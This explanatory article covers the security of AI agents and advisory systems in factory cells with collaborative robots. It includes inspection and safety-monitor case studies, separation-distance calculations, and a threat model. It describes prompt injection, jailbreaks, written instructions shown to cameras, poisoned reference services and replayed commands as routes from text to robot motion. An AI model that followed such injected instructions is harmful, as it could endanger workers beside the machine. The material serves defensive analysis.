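# Security of AI agents and advisory systems in factories with collaborative robots

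## AI agents, advisory systems and collaborative robots on the factory floor

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot, usually a single arm, used where people may share its space while it runs. Factories have begun to connect two kinds of AI software to these workplaces. An AI agent uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, for instance by changing a machine setting or starting a robot program. An advisory system gives recommendations or explanations and leaves the action to a person. The security of both depends mainly on who can influence what the software reads, recommends or does, and on whether that influence can affect a moving machine and the person beside it.

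### The equipment in a robot cell

Operational technology (OT) means programmable devices that monitor or control something physical, such as a plant's equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, uses the term in this sense.

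A robot cell, the workstation around one or more robots, usually has several control devices. The programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs the cell by reading inputs, running its program and setting outputs in a fixed, repeating cycle. It advances the conveyor and signals the robot when a part is ready. Workers monitor and control the process on the operator display, or human-machine interface (HMI). The robot controller takes in sensor signals and sends motion commands to the arm and its tool. Workers usually program it through a teach pendant, a portable control unit.

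A safety controller runs only the safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. It may be a separate box or a protected part of the robot controller. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for US workplace inspectors, notes that these safety-related parts must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest of the control system.

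### One request, three arrangements

Suppose a cobot takes metal housings from a tray and sets them one by one in a fixture, where a worker presses in a seal. Each cycle takes 40 seconds, so the cell finishes 90 housings an hour. A production manager asks an AI system to raise the cell's output.

An advisory system goes through the cycle records and finds that the arm spends eight seconds of every cycle on two one-metre moves at 250 millimetres per second. It recommends raising the speed to 500 millimetres per second, which would cut the moves to four seconds and the cycle to 36, so the cell would make 100 housings an hour. The arm keeps its old speed while a technician reads the recommendation, looks at where the worker's hands go, and decides whether to enter the new speed on the teach pendant.

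An agent that needs approval does the same analysis and also prepares the change. The technician reads a summary on the operator display and presses a button, and the agent writes the new value to the robot controller. This saves some typing, but the technician now judges a summary instead of the command sent to the controller, and the two may differ unless somebody has built a check that they match.

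An agent that acts alone writes the value, monitors the count for an hour, and perhaps then tries 600. The worker may learn of the change by seeing the arm move differently.

The same language model (a model trained on text that generates responses to written requests) could be part of all of these systems. Liang and Tong (2025), in *LLM-Powered AI Agent Systems and Their Applications in Industry*, distinguish the model from the agent that contains it. Their agent takes in a task, gathers context from databases and other software, and uses the model to form a plan. A filter checks the plan against rules and formats. The agent then turns the plan into commands, senses the result and repeats the cycle. Without the execution step, the system is advisory. An assessor can therefore learn more from the tools and permissions a plant grants a product than from the label "agent", which vendors also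 apply to software that only makes recommendations.

CISA makes a similar distinction between "passive" and "active" AI. Plants can feed the recommendations of passive AI into their existing process for approving changes. Active AI influences control directly, and problems can escalate before operators notice them. Some vendors market a gradual move from passive to active AI. Sight Machine (2026), a maker of industrial AI software, announced crews of agents that pursue goals such as maximum throughput. The agents first simulate options and recommend settings, and a manufacturer can later let them control specific settings directly. This closely matches the housing cell's request, but the announcement previews a product and gives no results from a plant.

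### Where AI sits in a plant today

Security engineers use the Purdue model to locate such software within a plant. The model sorts devices and networks into levels from 0, nearest the physical process, to 5, the corporate network. The table follows CISA's version, which lists levels 4 and 5 together.

| Level | What it contains | Established and potential AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal deviations |
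| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar controllers for a process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator displays and supervisory systems for one process, line or cell | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production-management software, databases of machine records | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
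| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT for business processes and decisions | AI agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

A robot controller belongs beside the PLC at level 1. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant's OT network. An agent that can carry out a request such as "raise the output of this cell" crosses these levels, because it turns a sentence in a business system into a number in a level 1 controller.

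AI already both advises and acts in working plants. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes Roper, a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, where AI cameras watch the assembly lines. When a camera spots an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music. AI also flags motors that run hot, and plant managers across the company can start the day with AI-generated reports on problems and possible fixes. The camera system's action, stopping a line, is about the easiest one to hand over to AI because a stopped line seldom hurts anybody. But the company's vice president of manufacturing puts the cost of a halted line at $300 to $500 a minute, so someone who wanted to harm the company would have reason to cause false stops.

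AI has a more direct role in control at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) reports that several of its agents control acid gas removal themselves. They use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and then connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. The plant initially used 10 to 15% less amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam and around 5% less power, but these are the supplier's own figures and a detailed evaluation is still under way. A gas plant is also quite different from a robot cell, and the agents are not language models. They do a narrow job based on the state of the process, so text hidden in a document would not affect them, although false sensor readings might.

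Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* reports from the SPS 2026 trade show that AI models on industrial computers can connect to Siemens machine controllers (PLCs) in real time, for uses including motion control. Siemens is also developing a robot for its Erlangen factory that opens cartons and removes reels of components, using AI models to work out the steps from camera images. Research on such robots often uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

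Another Siemens product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, works on the program rather than the running machine. It writes PLC code and configures devices inside Siemens's engineering software. According to *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent umí nejen radit, ale i samostatně jednat*, a promotional text on Lupa.cz, more than a hundred companies in nineteen countries have piloted it. A mistake or a planted instruction in such code could go unnoticed until production starts.

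Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, screened 2,341 publications on industrial agents built on large general-purpose models and analysed 88. Three quarters described systems at the prototype or early validation stage, and only eight (9.1%) offered evidence oriented towards deployment. Most systems helped users, monitored equipment or optimised a process. Few took over planning and scheduling, the traditional work of industrial agents. Compared with the conventional agents in an earlier survey, the new ones were much stronger at interacting with people and handling uncertainty, but much weaker at negotiating with one another.

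Published papers give an incomplete picture of what factories use, because companies have little reason to describe their plants in print and the newest products are too recent to be covered. Still, the trade press reports much the same. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes agents that mostly route work, check data and recommend actions, with limited use in production. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, find that current applications often follow workflows that people defined in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that agents will eventually take over much of the coordination in factories, but concedes that they are not yet reliable enough for unsupervised industrial use. For now, AI that acts on machinery by itself tends to have a narrow task, and systems that accept open-ended requests mostly give advice.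 Products like Sight Machine's would accept open-ended requests and also act on machinery by themselves.

### Four ways to share a space with a robot

The international committee behind ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, abandoned the term "collaborative robot" in the 2025 edition because it suggests a type of machine. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the committee now treats collaboration as a property of the application, which includes the workpiece, the program and the supporting machines as well as the arm. In the housing cell, for example, the arm may be light and padded, but a sharp edge on the housing could reach the worker first. OSHA warns that even robots with a payload of 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. It also wants a separate risk assessment for each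 of two identical robots in one plant, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

Engineers have four classic methods for letting people into the robot's space. In one of them, the monitored stop, the robot halts when a sensor detects a person, but its motors stay powered. The safety system monitors the robot while it is stationary, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. Once the sensors confirm that nobody is there, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a restart button. OSHA treats the monitored stop only as a supplement to the other methods.

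In hand guiding, the worker holds down a switch and steers the arm, for example to carry a heavy box to a truck. The arm moves only while the worker directs it.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the moving robot away from people. When a scanner or similar sensor detects someone approaching, the robot slows, and if the person comes closer, it stops before contact. This depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop in time, and on the robot keeping to its speed, so OSHA asks for a safety function that monitors the speed.

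Power and force limiting allows contact between robot and person but keeps it harmless. Some arms are too weak or slow to injure anyone. Others have torque sensors in every joint and safety logic that slows or stops the arm on contact. Engineers check the force and pressure for each part of the body the robot could touch, and they distinguish between a knock to a hand that is free to move and a squeeze that traps the hand against a fixture. The robot must not touch the face, temples or throat. Many cells combine this method with separation monitoring, so that the robot runs fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable when somebody is.

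These methods limit the safe ways to raise the cell's output. Doubling the arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and lengthens its stopping distance. Under power and force limiting, a collision at 500 millimetres per second could exceed the permitted force. Under separation monitoring, the robot would have to start slowing while the worker was farther away, which might cancel the four seconds saved. Force-limited arms in collaborative applications usually run far below their maximum speed. Software that has the cycle records but not the risk assessment may treat that margin as spare capacity.

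### Prompt injection, errors and attacks

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an advisory system recommend a bad speed without breaking into the robot controller. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction. It is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of input and cannot reliably tell them apart.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions directly. For example, a worker might tell the shop-floor assistant to drop its usual style and answer everyone in rhyme. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in material that the model reads or senses, such as a maintenance log, a web page or a label in front of a camera. For example, the supplier's data sheet for the seal might contain a line in tiny print telling any AI system to end its answers by praising the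 canteen soup. A technician who asks for the correct pressing force then gets it, followed by praise for the soup. The technician has done nothing wrong and may never have opened the data sheet. The line takes effect because the sheet crossed a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one, and nothing there prevented the model from treating the line as an instruction.

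Safety and security are different. Safety here means that the machinery injures no one. Security means that unauthorized people cannot influence the system or the information in it, read what is confidential, or put the system out of use. If a worn gripper drops a housing on someone's foot, that is a safety failure with no attacker. An intruder who falsifies the hourly count on the operator display breaches security without endangering anyone. An intruder who raises a robot arm's speed limit breaches security and also endangers people.

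The same bad advice can also come from a model error, and the technician sees the same number on the screen whether the model erred or somebody planted it. A language model may hallucinate, or produce a plausible falsehood, and recommend 500 millimetres per second based on a test that never took place. A predictive model may drift, losing accuracy as production changes and new data no longer resembles its training data.

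A plant can estimate the rate of accidental errors by testing the system on ordinary work. An attacker looks for a rare input that makes the system fail, chooses when to use it, and reuses it as long as it works, so a low error rate in normal use is weak evidence that the system resists attack. A speed limit in the safety controller restricts the arm's speed whether the failure is accidental or deliberate, provided that neither the AI system nor the attacker can change the limit.

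## An inspection cell with a robot arm, and how its requirements differ from office software

Whether an AI system can change a cell's speed limit depends on which parts can send commands to which, and few factories publish that. Silverline, a Turkish kitchen appliance maker, has a cell for which this information is public. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes how Ünal, Okasha and colleagues built it on a working assembly line for cooker hoods, as part of an EU-funded research project.

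### The Silverline cell, part by part

The inspection robot is a UR10e, a cobot arm from the Danish company Universal Robots. It stands beside the conveyor and moves an industrial camera and a ring of lights over the glass and metal surfaces of each hood. Another cobot, a Comau Racer-5, runs functional tests, while an electrical tester checks the grounding and a microphone records the sound. A server next to the cell coordinates all this through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), open-source software that programs in a robot system use to exchange messages.

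The server also runs two neural networks. The hood tracker uses a security camera overlooking the cell to follow each hood along the conveyor, and it triggers the inspection once a hood has stood still in front of the arm for more than three seconds. The defect detector examines the images from the arm's camera, marks suspicious areas on the operator's screen and sounds an alert. The operator decides whether to accept the hood.

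The defect detector is therefore an advisory system, while the hood tracker's output starts the robot arm. This action is narrow because the arm then follows a programmed inspection path. Neither network is a language model, so a sentence in a document could not redirect it. But anyone who could make the tracker register a stationary hood could start the arm when they chose, for instance while the operator is leaning over the conveyor.

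MoveIt 2, a conventional motion-planning program, calculates the arm's path and checks it against a geometric model of the cell. If something is in the way, it finds another path or slows the arm. This gives some protection against a badly timed start, as long as the model of the cell is right. But the planner runs on the same server as the neural networks, so an intruder who took over the server would control both. The intruder could also use the remote-control package that lets engineers steer the arm from another computer.

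A Siemens S7-1200 PLC with its own operator panel handles the emergency-stop buttons and monitors the robot's speed. It communicates over Profisafe, a protocol for safety messages on industrial networks. When someone presses a button, the PLC halts all motion without waiting for the server. The UR10e's built-in force limiting adds further protection.

By design, the AI can influence when the arm starts, what the operator sees and what goes into the records, while the emergency stop and speed monitoring act independently of it. Ünal and colleagues describe this separation but do not test it, and they report no security test of the cell. The devices share a local network, so a plant engineer would want to check whether a program on the server can access the PLC's settings.

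The cell has done well on the measures its builders chose. A quality check takes 61 seconds, down from 82, and one operator now does the work of three. The defect detector is right about 85% of the time. Most of its errors are false alarms, many of them on white hoods, where the backlit icons on the control panel look like scratches. The builders accepted this because the operator looks at every area the detector flags. This review works well for false alarms but poorly for missed defects, because nothing directs the operator to unflagged areas, and eye tracking found that operators looked at the product 82% less often than before. Someone who wanted faulty hoods to pass would therefore try to suppress flags. The builders also added a filter that catches low-confidence predictions before they become robot commands. It helps with unfamiliar images, but not with images that an attacker has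 designed to produce wrong predictions with high confidence.

### A neural network in the safety chain

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, gave a neural network the more delicate job of slowing or stopping the robot when people come near. The researchers work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and tested the system at the company's factory in Pohang. The two-armed robot inserts three cables into each electric motor and solders them. It ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors, while workers came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors.

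A laser sensor in the corner of the workstation measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Software divides the space into cubes with 5-centimetre sides and labels those that belong to the robot and its tools. Ten times a second, the network estimates which cubes something else occupies, including cubes the sensor cannot see. The robot stops if these make up more than 0.1% of the stop zone around the work area. The fixed stop zone has 8,910 cubes, so nine occupied cubes, a little over a litre of space, are enough to stop the robot. If the network finds something only in the slow-down zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed.

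*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the simpler, conventional arrangement, in which a laser scanner sweeps a horizontal plane and measures the distance to the nearest person. The robot stops if the person is inside an inner field and runs at full speed if the outer field is clear. If the person is in the outer field but not the inner one, the robot's speed increases linearly with the distance. An engineer can check that rule on paper, whereas the behaviour of a neural network depends on its training data.

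Neuromeka's training data gives some reason for caution. In simulation, the network learned to detect boxes of random sizes that stood in for workers. It learned not to report nonexistent obstacles from 7 minutes and 23 seconds of real recordings, which show the cell running with nobody near it. The monitor responded repeatedly to real workers during the factory run. But the failure that matters is missing a person, and five hours with a few workers is a small sample for estimating how often that happens.

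The benefit is fewer needless stops. Kim and colleagues replayed sensor data from the production of ten motors and estimated that their monitor lengthened production time by 9%, compared with 23% for a rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 0.2 metres of the table. This comparison slightly overstates the monitor's advantage, because the simple rule had no slow-down zone and many conventional cells have one.

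Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. The robot's own collision detection serves as a backup. They calculated that at the reduced speed, 70% of normal, the arm could hit someone with a peak energy of 0.295 joules. This is below the limit they used for a hand (0.49 joules) but 2.7 times the limit for a face (0.11 joules). They consider contact with the head unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, though a worker bending down to pick up a cable would bring their head into that range. Slowing the arm to 43% of normal speed would reduce the energy to about the limit for the face.

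If somebody fooled the defect detector in the Silverline cell, a scratched hood might reach a customer. In the Pohang cell, the arm could keep its full speed next to a person if somebody fooled the monitor, and the remaining automatic protection would act only after contact.

### Priorities and timing

Office security mainly protects secrets such as customer records, salaries and passwords. In both cells the worst outcome is an injury, and the next worst is a halt in production. Silverline would lose little if someone copied its pictures of cooker hoods, but an unexpected start of the arm could break a worker's wrist. Secrecy still has some importance, since a robot program reveals how a company makes its product, and a plan of the safety zones would help an attacker. But a measure that protects secrets is not worth using if it makes the arm slower to stop.

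Timing is also stricter. When an office program answers two seconds late, its user waits. In a robot cell the person and the arm keep moving in the meantime, which is one reason why PLCs run on a fixed cycle, often of a few milliseconds. For speed and separation monitoring, the collaborative method that keeps a moving robot away from people, engineers convert each delay into a distance:

**S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z**

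S is the protective separation distance. The terms below follow *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021), and the values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vₕ | Speed at which the person approaches | 1.6 m/s |
| Tᵣ | Reaction time, from detecting the person until the robot begins to brake | 0.1 s |
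| Tₛ | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.3 s |
| vᵣ | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1.0 m/s |
| Sₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance, how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m together with Z |
| Z | Allowance for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | see C |

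The person walks for the whole 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. With the 0.2 metres for intrusion and measurement errors, the total is 1.09 metres.

If the decision to stop had to wait two seconds for an answer from a language model, the reaction time would become 2.1 seconds. The person would cover 3.84 metres and the robot 2.1 metres before it began to brake, so the required distance would rise to 6.29 metres. Few cells have that much free floor around them. Each additional tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the distance at these speeds. Silverline's vision system needs about half a second from taking a picture to displaying the result. This is fast enough for finding scratches, but as an extra step in detecting people it would increase the distance to 2.39 metres.

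The calculation must also use the longest possible delay rather than the average. A model on a remote server may usually respond in two seconds, take twenty when the network is busy, and sometimes not respond at all. This is a strong reason to keep language models out of the stopping path altogether, however good their judgement becomes.

The result depends heavily on how fast engineers assume the person moves. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same formula for a UR5, a smaller arm from Universal Robots, and gets about 0.35 metres. It assumes that the person moves towards the robot at only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. At 1.6 metres per second, the distance would be about 0.18 metres longer. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes the usual speeds from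 ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective devices: 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching arm.

Assumptions about the robot matter just as much. Neuromeka also tried a version of its monitor that uses this formula to adjust the stop zone to the arm's speed, and assumed that the arm stops within 10 milliseconds and 5 millimetres. The UR5 calculation uses 150 milliseconds, from the manufacturer's data sheet. The two arms and their speeds differ, but if Neuromeka's arm did need 150 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second would get 28 centimetres closer than the monitor allows for.

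Even values that were correct can become wrong as a machine ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and the sensor's uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person standing 2 metres away, who had 10 centimetres to spare, is now 86 centimetres too close. Wear, dirt or a heavier load can cause such changes. An AI agent that assigned heavier parts to the arm could therefore make the configured distance too short without changing any safety setting.

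Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell driverless vehicles from people, and shortening the distance at which the robot stops when the approaching object is a vehicle. The robot would then stop less often for passing vehicles. But if the system mistook a person for a vehicle, it would apply the shorter distance to that person, and the researchers note that clothing weakens the heat signal. Anyone who could influence the classification could therefore change how close a person can get before the robot stops.

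The formula is still current and comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO (2025) incorporated most of that document into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and cells. Hartmann and colleagues report that the distance formulas moved into Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The simplified form above assumes constant speeds, while the general form adds up the actual speeds over time. The papers on both cells still refer to the 2016 specification.

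The intrusion distance C comes from ISO 13855. According to Controls Drives Automation, the 2024 edition calls it DDS and bases it on whether a person can reach over, through or under the protective field. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives that edition's formula for placing protective devices as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where K is the approach speed and T is the overall time to stop. This formula has no term for a robot moving towards the person, so it cannot simply replace the formula for a moving arm.

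### Old equipment, patches and trusting protocols

Companies commonly replace office computers after a few years. Robot arms and PLCs often run for ten or twenty years, and some for longer, because they still work and replacing them means rebuilding the cell. AI software becomes outdated much faster. The Silverline server runs Ubuntu 22.04 and ROS 2 Humble, which were both released in 2022 and reach the end of standard support in 2027, less than two years after the cell's live demonstration in October 2025. The arm will probably far outlast them. A plant that relies on a hosted language model has even less time, since the supplier may withdraw a version after a year or two.

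An office computer can install a security patch overnight and restart. In a cell, somebody has to stop production, install the patch and test the machine again, because an update may change how quickly a driver responds or the order in which programs start. At Silverline, operators had to start each ROS 2 program by hand in the right order until the builders wrote a script that starts them all with one button. An update could disrupt that order. If it also added 60 milliseconds to the reaction time of a system that protects people, the formula would require about 16 centimetres more distance. Plants therefore save patches for the next planned stoppage, and known flaws stay unpatched until then.

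Retraining a neural network raises the same problem. When Silverline changed the lighting in the cell, the builders added new images to the training data. After such a change, somebody has to recheck how the detector handles white hoods. For a network like Neuromeka's monitor, retraining can change when the robot stops for a person, so it needs much more testing. The 2025 robot standard helps with part of this. Hartmann and colleagues report that it requires checksums (short codes calculated from the settings) for safety functions, so an engineer can confirm that an update has not changed the speed limit. A checksum of a network's file would show that the file had changed, but not whether the new version still recognises a crouching worker.

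Many factory protocols were designed when only trusted machines shared the network. Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common. Its basic form cannot verify who sent a command, so any device that can reach a PLC over Modbus can try to write a new value to it. Profisafe detects corrupted, late or misdirected messages, but its designers meant these checks to catch accidental errors, and an attacker with network access may be able to forge a message that passes them.

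ROS 2 offers authentication and encryption, but the builder has to switch them on. Silverline's builders had a harmless mix-up when they connected their two arms, because the programs acted on the name of a message without regard to its sender. Both arms' software used the same message names, and neither robot worked reliably until each had its own set. Separate names fixed the mix-up, but they would not stop an intruder who used the right name on purpose.

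### When blocking or stopping does harm

An office filter can often judge a message by its content, since a password request from a stranger is suspicious in any circumstances. The danger of a robot command depends on the state of the cell. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space and possibly catastrophic next to a person. At Silverline, the command to begin an inspection is harmless while the operator is at the screen and dangerous while the operator's hands are on the hood. To distinguish these cases, a filter needs current information from the cell as well as the command, and an attacker may be able to falsify that information too.

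Mistakes are also harder to reverse. An office worker can restore yesterday's version of a spreadsheet, but restoring yesterday's robot program does not repair a crushed finger or remove a badly soldered motor from a product that has already left the factory. Checks therefore have to happen before the robot moves, which also slows production.

It is often right to block a doubtful command and shut the machine down if the doubt persists, and a worker's emergency stop should never have to wait for software approval. But a command can be part of a sequence that is safe only once it is complete. If an arm has trapped a worker's hand against a fixture, a command that looks like an unexpected movement may be the one that frees the hand, and stopping the arm where it is may keep the hand trapped. ISO's robot standard has separate clauses on power loss, preventing people from becoming trapped, and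 moving a robot without drive power.

Other machines can also cause harm if they stop at the wrong moment. Some grippers need air pressure to hold a part and drop it when the supply fails. A soldering robot that stops with its iron on a circuit board keeps heating the board. A walking humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, and if someone cuts its power, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride.

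Even safe stops also cost money. In Pohang, restarting production after a solder feeder jam took 310 seconds. At the rate GE Appliances gives for a halted line, a stop of that length would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,600. Frequent false stops also tempt workers to bypass the device that causes them, and the 2025 standard includes guidance on preventing this at loading stations. Neuromeka's attempt to reduce needless stops could therefore improve safety as well as save money, but the gain would disappear if the network missed a person.

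Disconnecting a suspicious computer from the network is routine in an office. At Silverline, disconnecting the server would disable the hood tracker, the motion planner and the operator's inspection screen, though the emergency stop should still work. The plant could then halt the line or return to manual inspection. Manual inspection would need the two operators the new cell replaced at that station, and they would have to be in the building and still in practice.

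## Attack paths from an instruction to a moving robot

Engineers who know how an attack could get from a plant's server to a robot arm may be able to block that route and keep the server running. They look for such routes through threat modelling, in which they draw the system, mark where data enters it, and list what an attacker could do at each point. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies this method to a robot that follows plans from a language model.

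The robot Nagaraja and colleagues describe is an unmanned ground vehicle. A user gives it a task in ordinary language. A server near the robot adds a description of the surroundings and sends both to a language model hosted by another company. The model returns a plan, which the server converts into commands and sends to the robot by radio. They treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor", but the system is an AI agent because the server carries out the plan without human approval.

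### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes (programs that act on data), its data stores, the data flows between them, and external entities such as users or outside services. Nagaraja and colleagues draw six processes, five on the server and the robot itself as the sixth. On the server, the user interface accepts tasks, and a vision program turns camera images and sensor readings into a description of the scene. The prompt builder combines the task with that description, stored context and the safety rules. An interaction manager exchanges messages with the language model, and an orchestrator turns the resulting plan into commands. Three data stores hold the session memory, the robot's available skills, and the prompts and safety rules.

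STRIDE is a checklist Microsoft developed for finding threats in such a diagram. Its letters stand for six types of threat. The table shows how each applies to the cobot cell where a worker presses seals into housings.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example in the housing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as somebody or something else | An intruder logs in with the production manager's password |
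| Tampering | Changing data or commands | Someone changes a speed from 250 to 500 millimetres per second on its way to the robot controller |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | No reliable record shows who changed the speed |
| Information disclosure | Reading confidential data | A competitor copies the robot program |
| Denial of service | Putting something out of use | A flood of network traffic cuts off the operator display |
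| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those granted | An account that may only read the hourly count starts a robot program |

Only processes are open to all six threat types. An attacker can alter, read or block a data flow, for example, but cannot impersonate one, because a flow has no identity. Analysts can go through a diagram element by element, as *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) does. Nagaraja and colleagues instead examined each point where data crosses a trust boundary, because the assumptions about what is safe to accept change there.

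### Two boundaries and six crossings

One trust boundary surrounds the server and the other the robot. The user, the hosted language model, a fixed camera, external information services and the physical surroundings are outside both. Data crosses the boundaries in six places. The last column of the table is an inference because the original model has no robot arm.

| Crossing | What passes | Some of the threats | Counterpart in the housing cell |
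|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Tasks in, status out | Stolen passwords, harmful instructions, false status messages | The screen where the manager asks for more output |
| Model link | Prompts out, plans in | Replaced plans, leaked prompts, unsafe plans from an unaltered model | The connection to a hosted language model |
| Fixed camera | Video in | Substituted video, misleading patterns or text | A camera above the fixture |
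| Outside services | Reference data in | False data, hidden instructions | Suppliers' databases |
| Robot link | Commands out, status and sensor data in | Altered or repeated commands, jamming | The cable to the robot controller |
| Surroundings | Movements out, observations in | Deceptive signs, false range readings, blinded cameras | The tray, the fixture and whatever the arm's sensors detect |

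A cable is harder to jam than a radio link, but an intruder on the plant network could still record a valid start command and send it again later. The replayed command would be identical to the original, but a worker's hands might now be in the fixture.

Nagaraja and colleagues sort the threats into three types. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, affect any networked computer. Adversarial threats are inputs that make a machine-learning system misinterpret what it senses. For example, a printed pattern can prevent a camera system from recognising a person. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, use language to redirect the model. A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to break its safety rules.

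Security specialists catalogue each family of attack separately, but the analysis found all three families at the same crossings. On the robot link, an intruder could alter a command, distort the images the robot sends back, or use those images to pass a written instruction to the language model. A factory might make its IT department responsible for the network, its automation engineers for the cameras and a supplier for the language model. Each could check its own part properly without anyone examining a route that runs through all three.

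### Three chains that end in movement

The shortest attack path begins when a user, or an intruder in a user's account, submits a task containing a harmful instruction. The user interface checks the format but cannot detect harmful intent. The prompt builder adds the safety rules, the stored context and the scene description, and the server sends the resulting prompt to the language model. If the model follows the harmful instruction despite the rules, it returns an unsafe plan, such as driving into a restricted area. The orchestrator then finds the matching skills in its library and sends the commands that move the robot.

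The programs along this route check the plan's form, but nothing independently checks what it means before the robot moves. Safety therefore depends on the language model's refusal, which the attacker is trying to overcome. According to the paper's attack tree, a diagram of the conditions for success, the attacker has to get the instruction in, the model has to produce an unsafe plan, and the later checks have to miss it, so a defender needs to prevent only one of these. In the housing cell, though, a useful check would have to account for more than the arm's technical limits. A rule that accepts any speed the arm can reach might reject 5,000 millimetres per second and accept 500, even if the risk assessment covers only 250.

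An attacker without an account can place a written instruction in view of the fixed camera. The vision program converts the image, including any writing in it, into a text description. The prompt builder inserts this description into the prompt, and the language model may follow the writing as if the operator had typed it. In older vision systems, a misleading image can cause a wrong classification but cannot rewrite the robot's task. A cobot cell is exposed to this attack only if a language model processes the camera's images or descriptions of them. A camera that supplies only the coordinates of the next housing gives an attacker little opportunity to pass a written instruction to the model.

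The remaining chain runs through tools on the model provider's side. While preparing a plan, the hosted language model may look something up in an outside service on its own. Suppose an attacker has added an entry to that service claiming that a new site policy suspends obstacle avoidance in one area, and the model returns a plan that follows it. The plant's server receives the plan but no record of the lookup, so nobody at the plant can check the source. If the plant's own server had made the lookup, it could at least have stored and inspected the answer.

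If the server saves a harmful instruction in the session memory, the prompt builder may also retrieve it for later tasks, after the attacker has gone. Tracing the instruction would be difficult because no component in the modelled system keeps logs that reveal tampering. After an injury, the owner could not prove whether the robot's movement came from the operator's words, the model's plan, a false image or an altered message.

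Nagaraja and colleagues assembled each chain from published attacks and did not attack a robot themselves. The evidence is strongest for the shortest chain, which draws on RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two attacks that produced harmful robot actions through language. The other two chains draw on attacks that redirected language models but involved no robot. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts through a physical body, adds evidence for the camera chain by describing written signs that redirect drones and driverless vehicles. The threat model also gives no likelihoods, so a plant that uses these chains would have to rank them itself. The farming study, by contrast, scores its threats to decide which deserve attention first.

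### The map of a cobot cell

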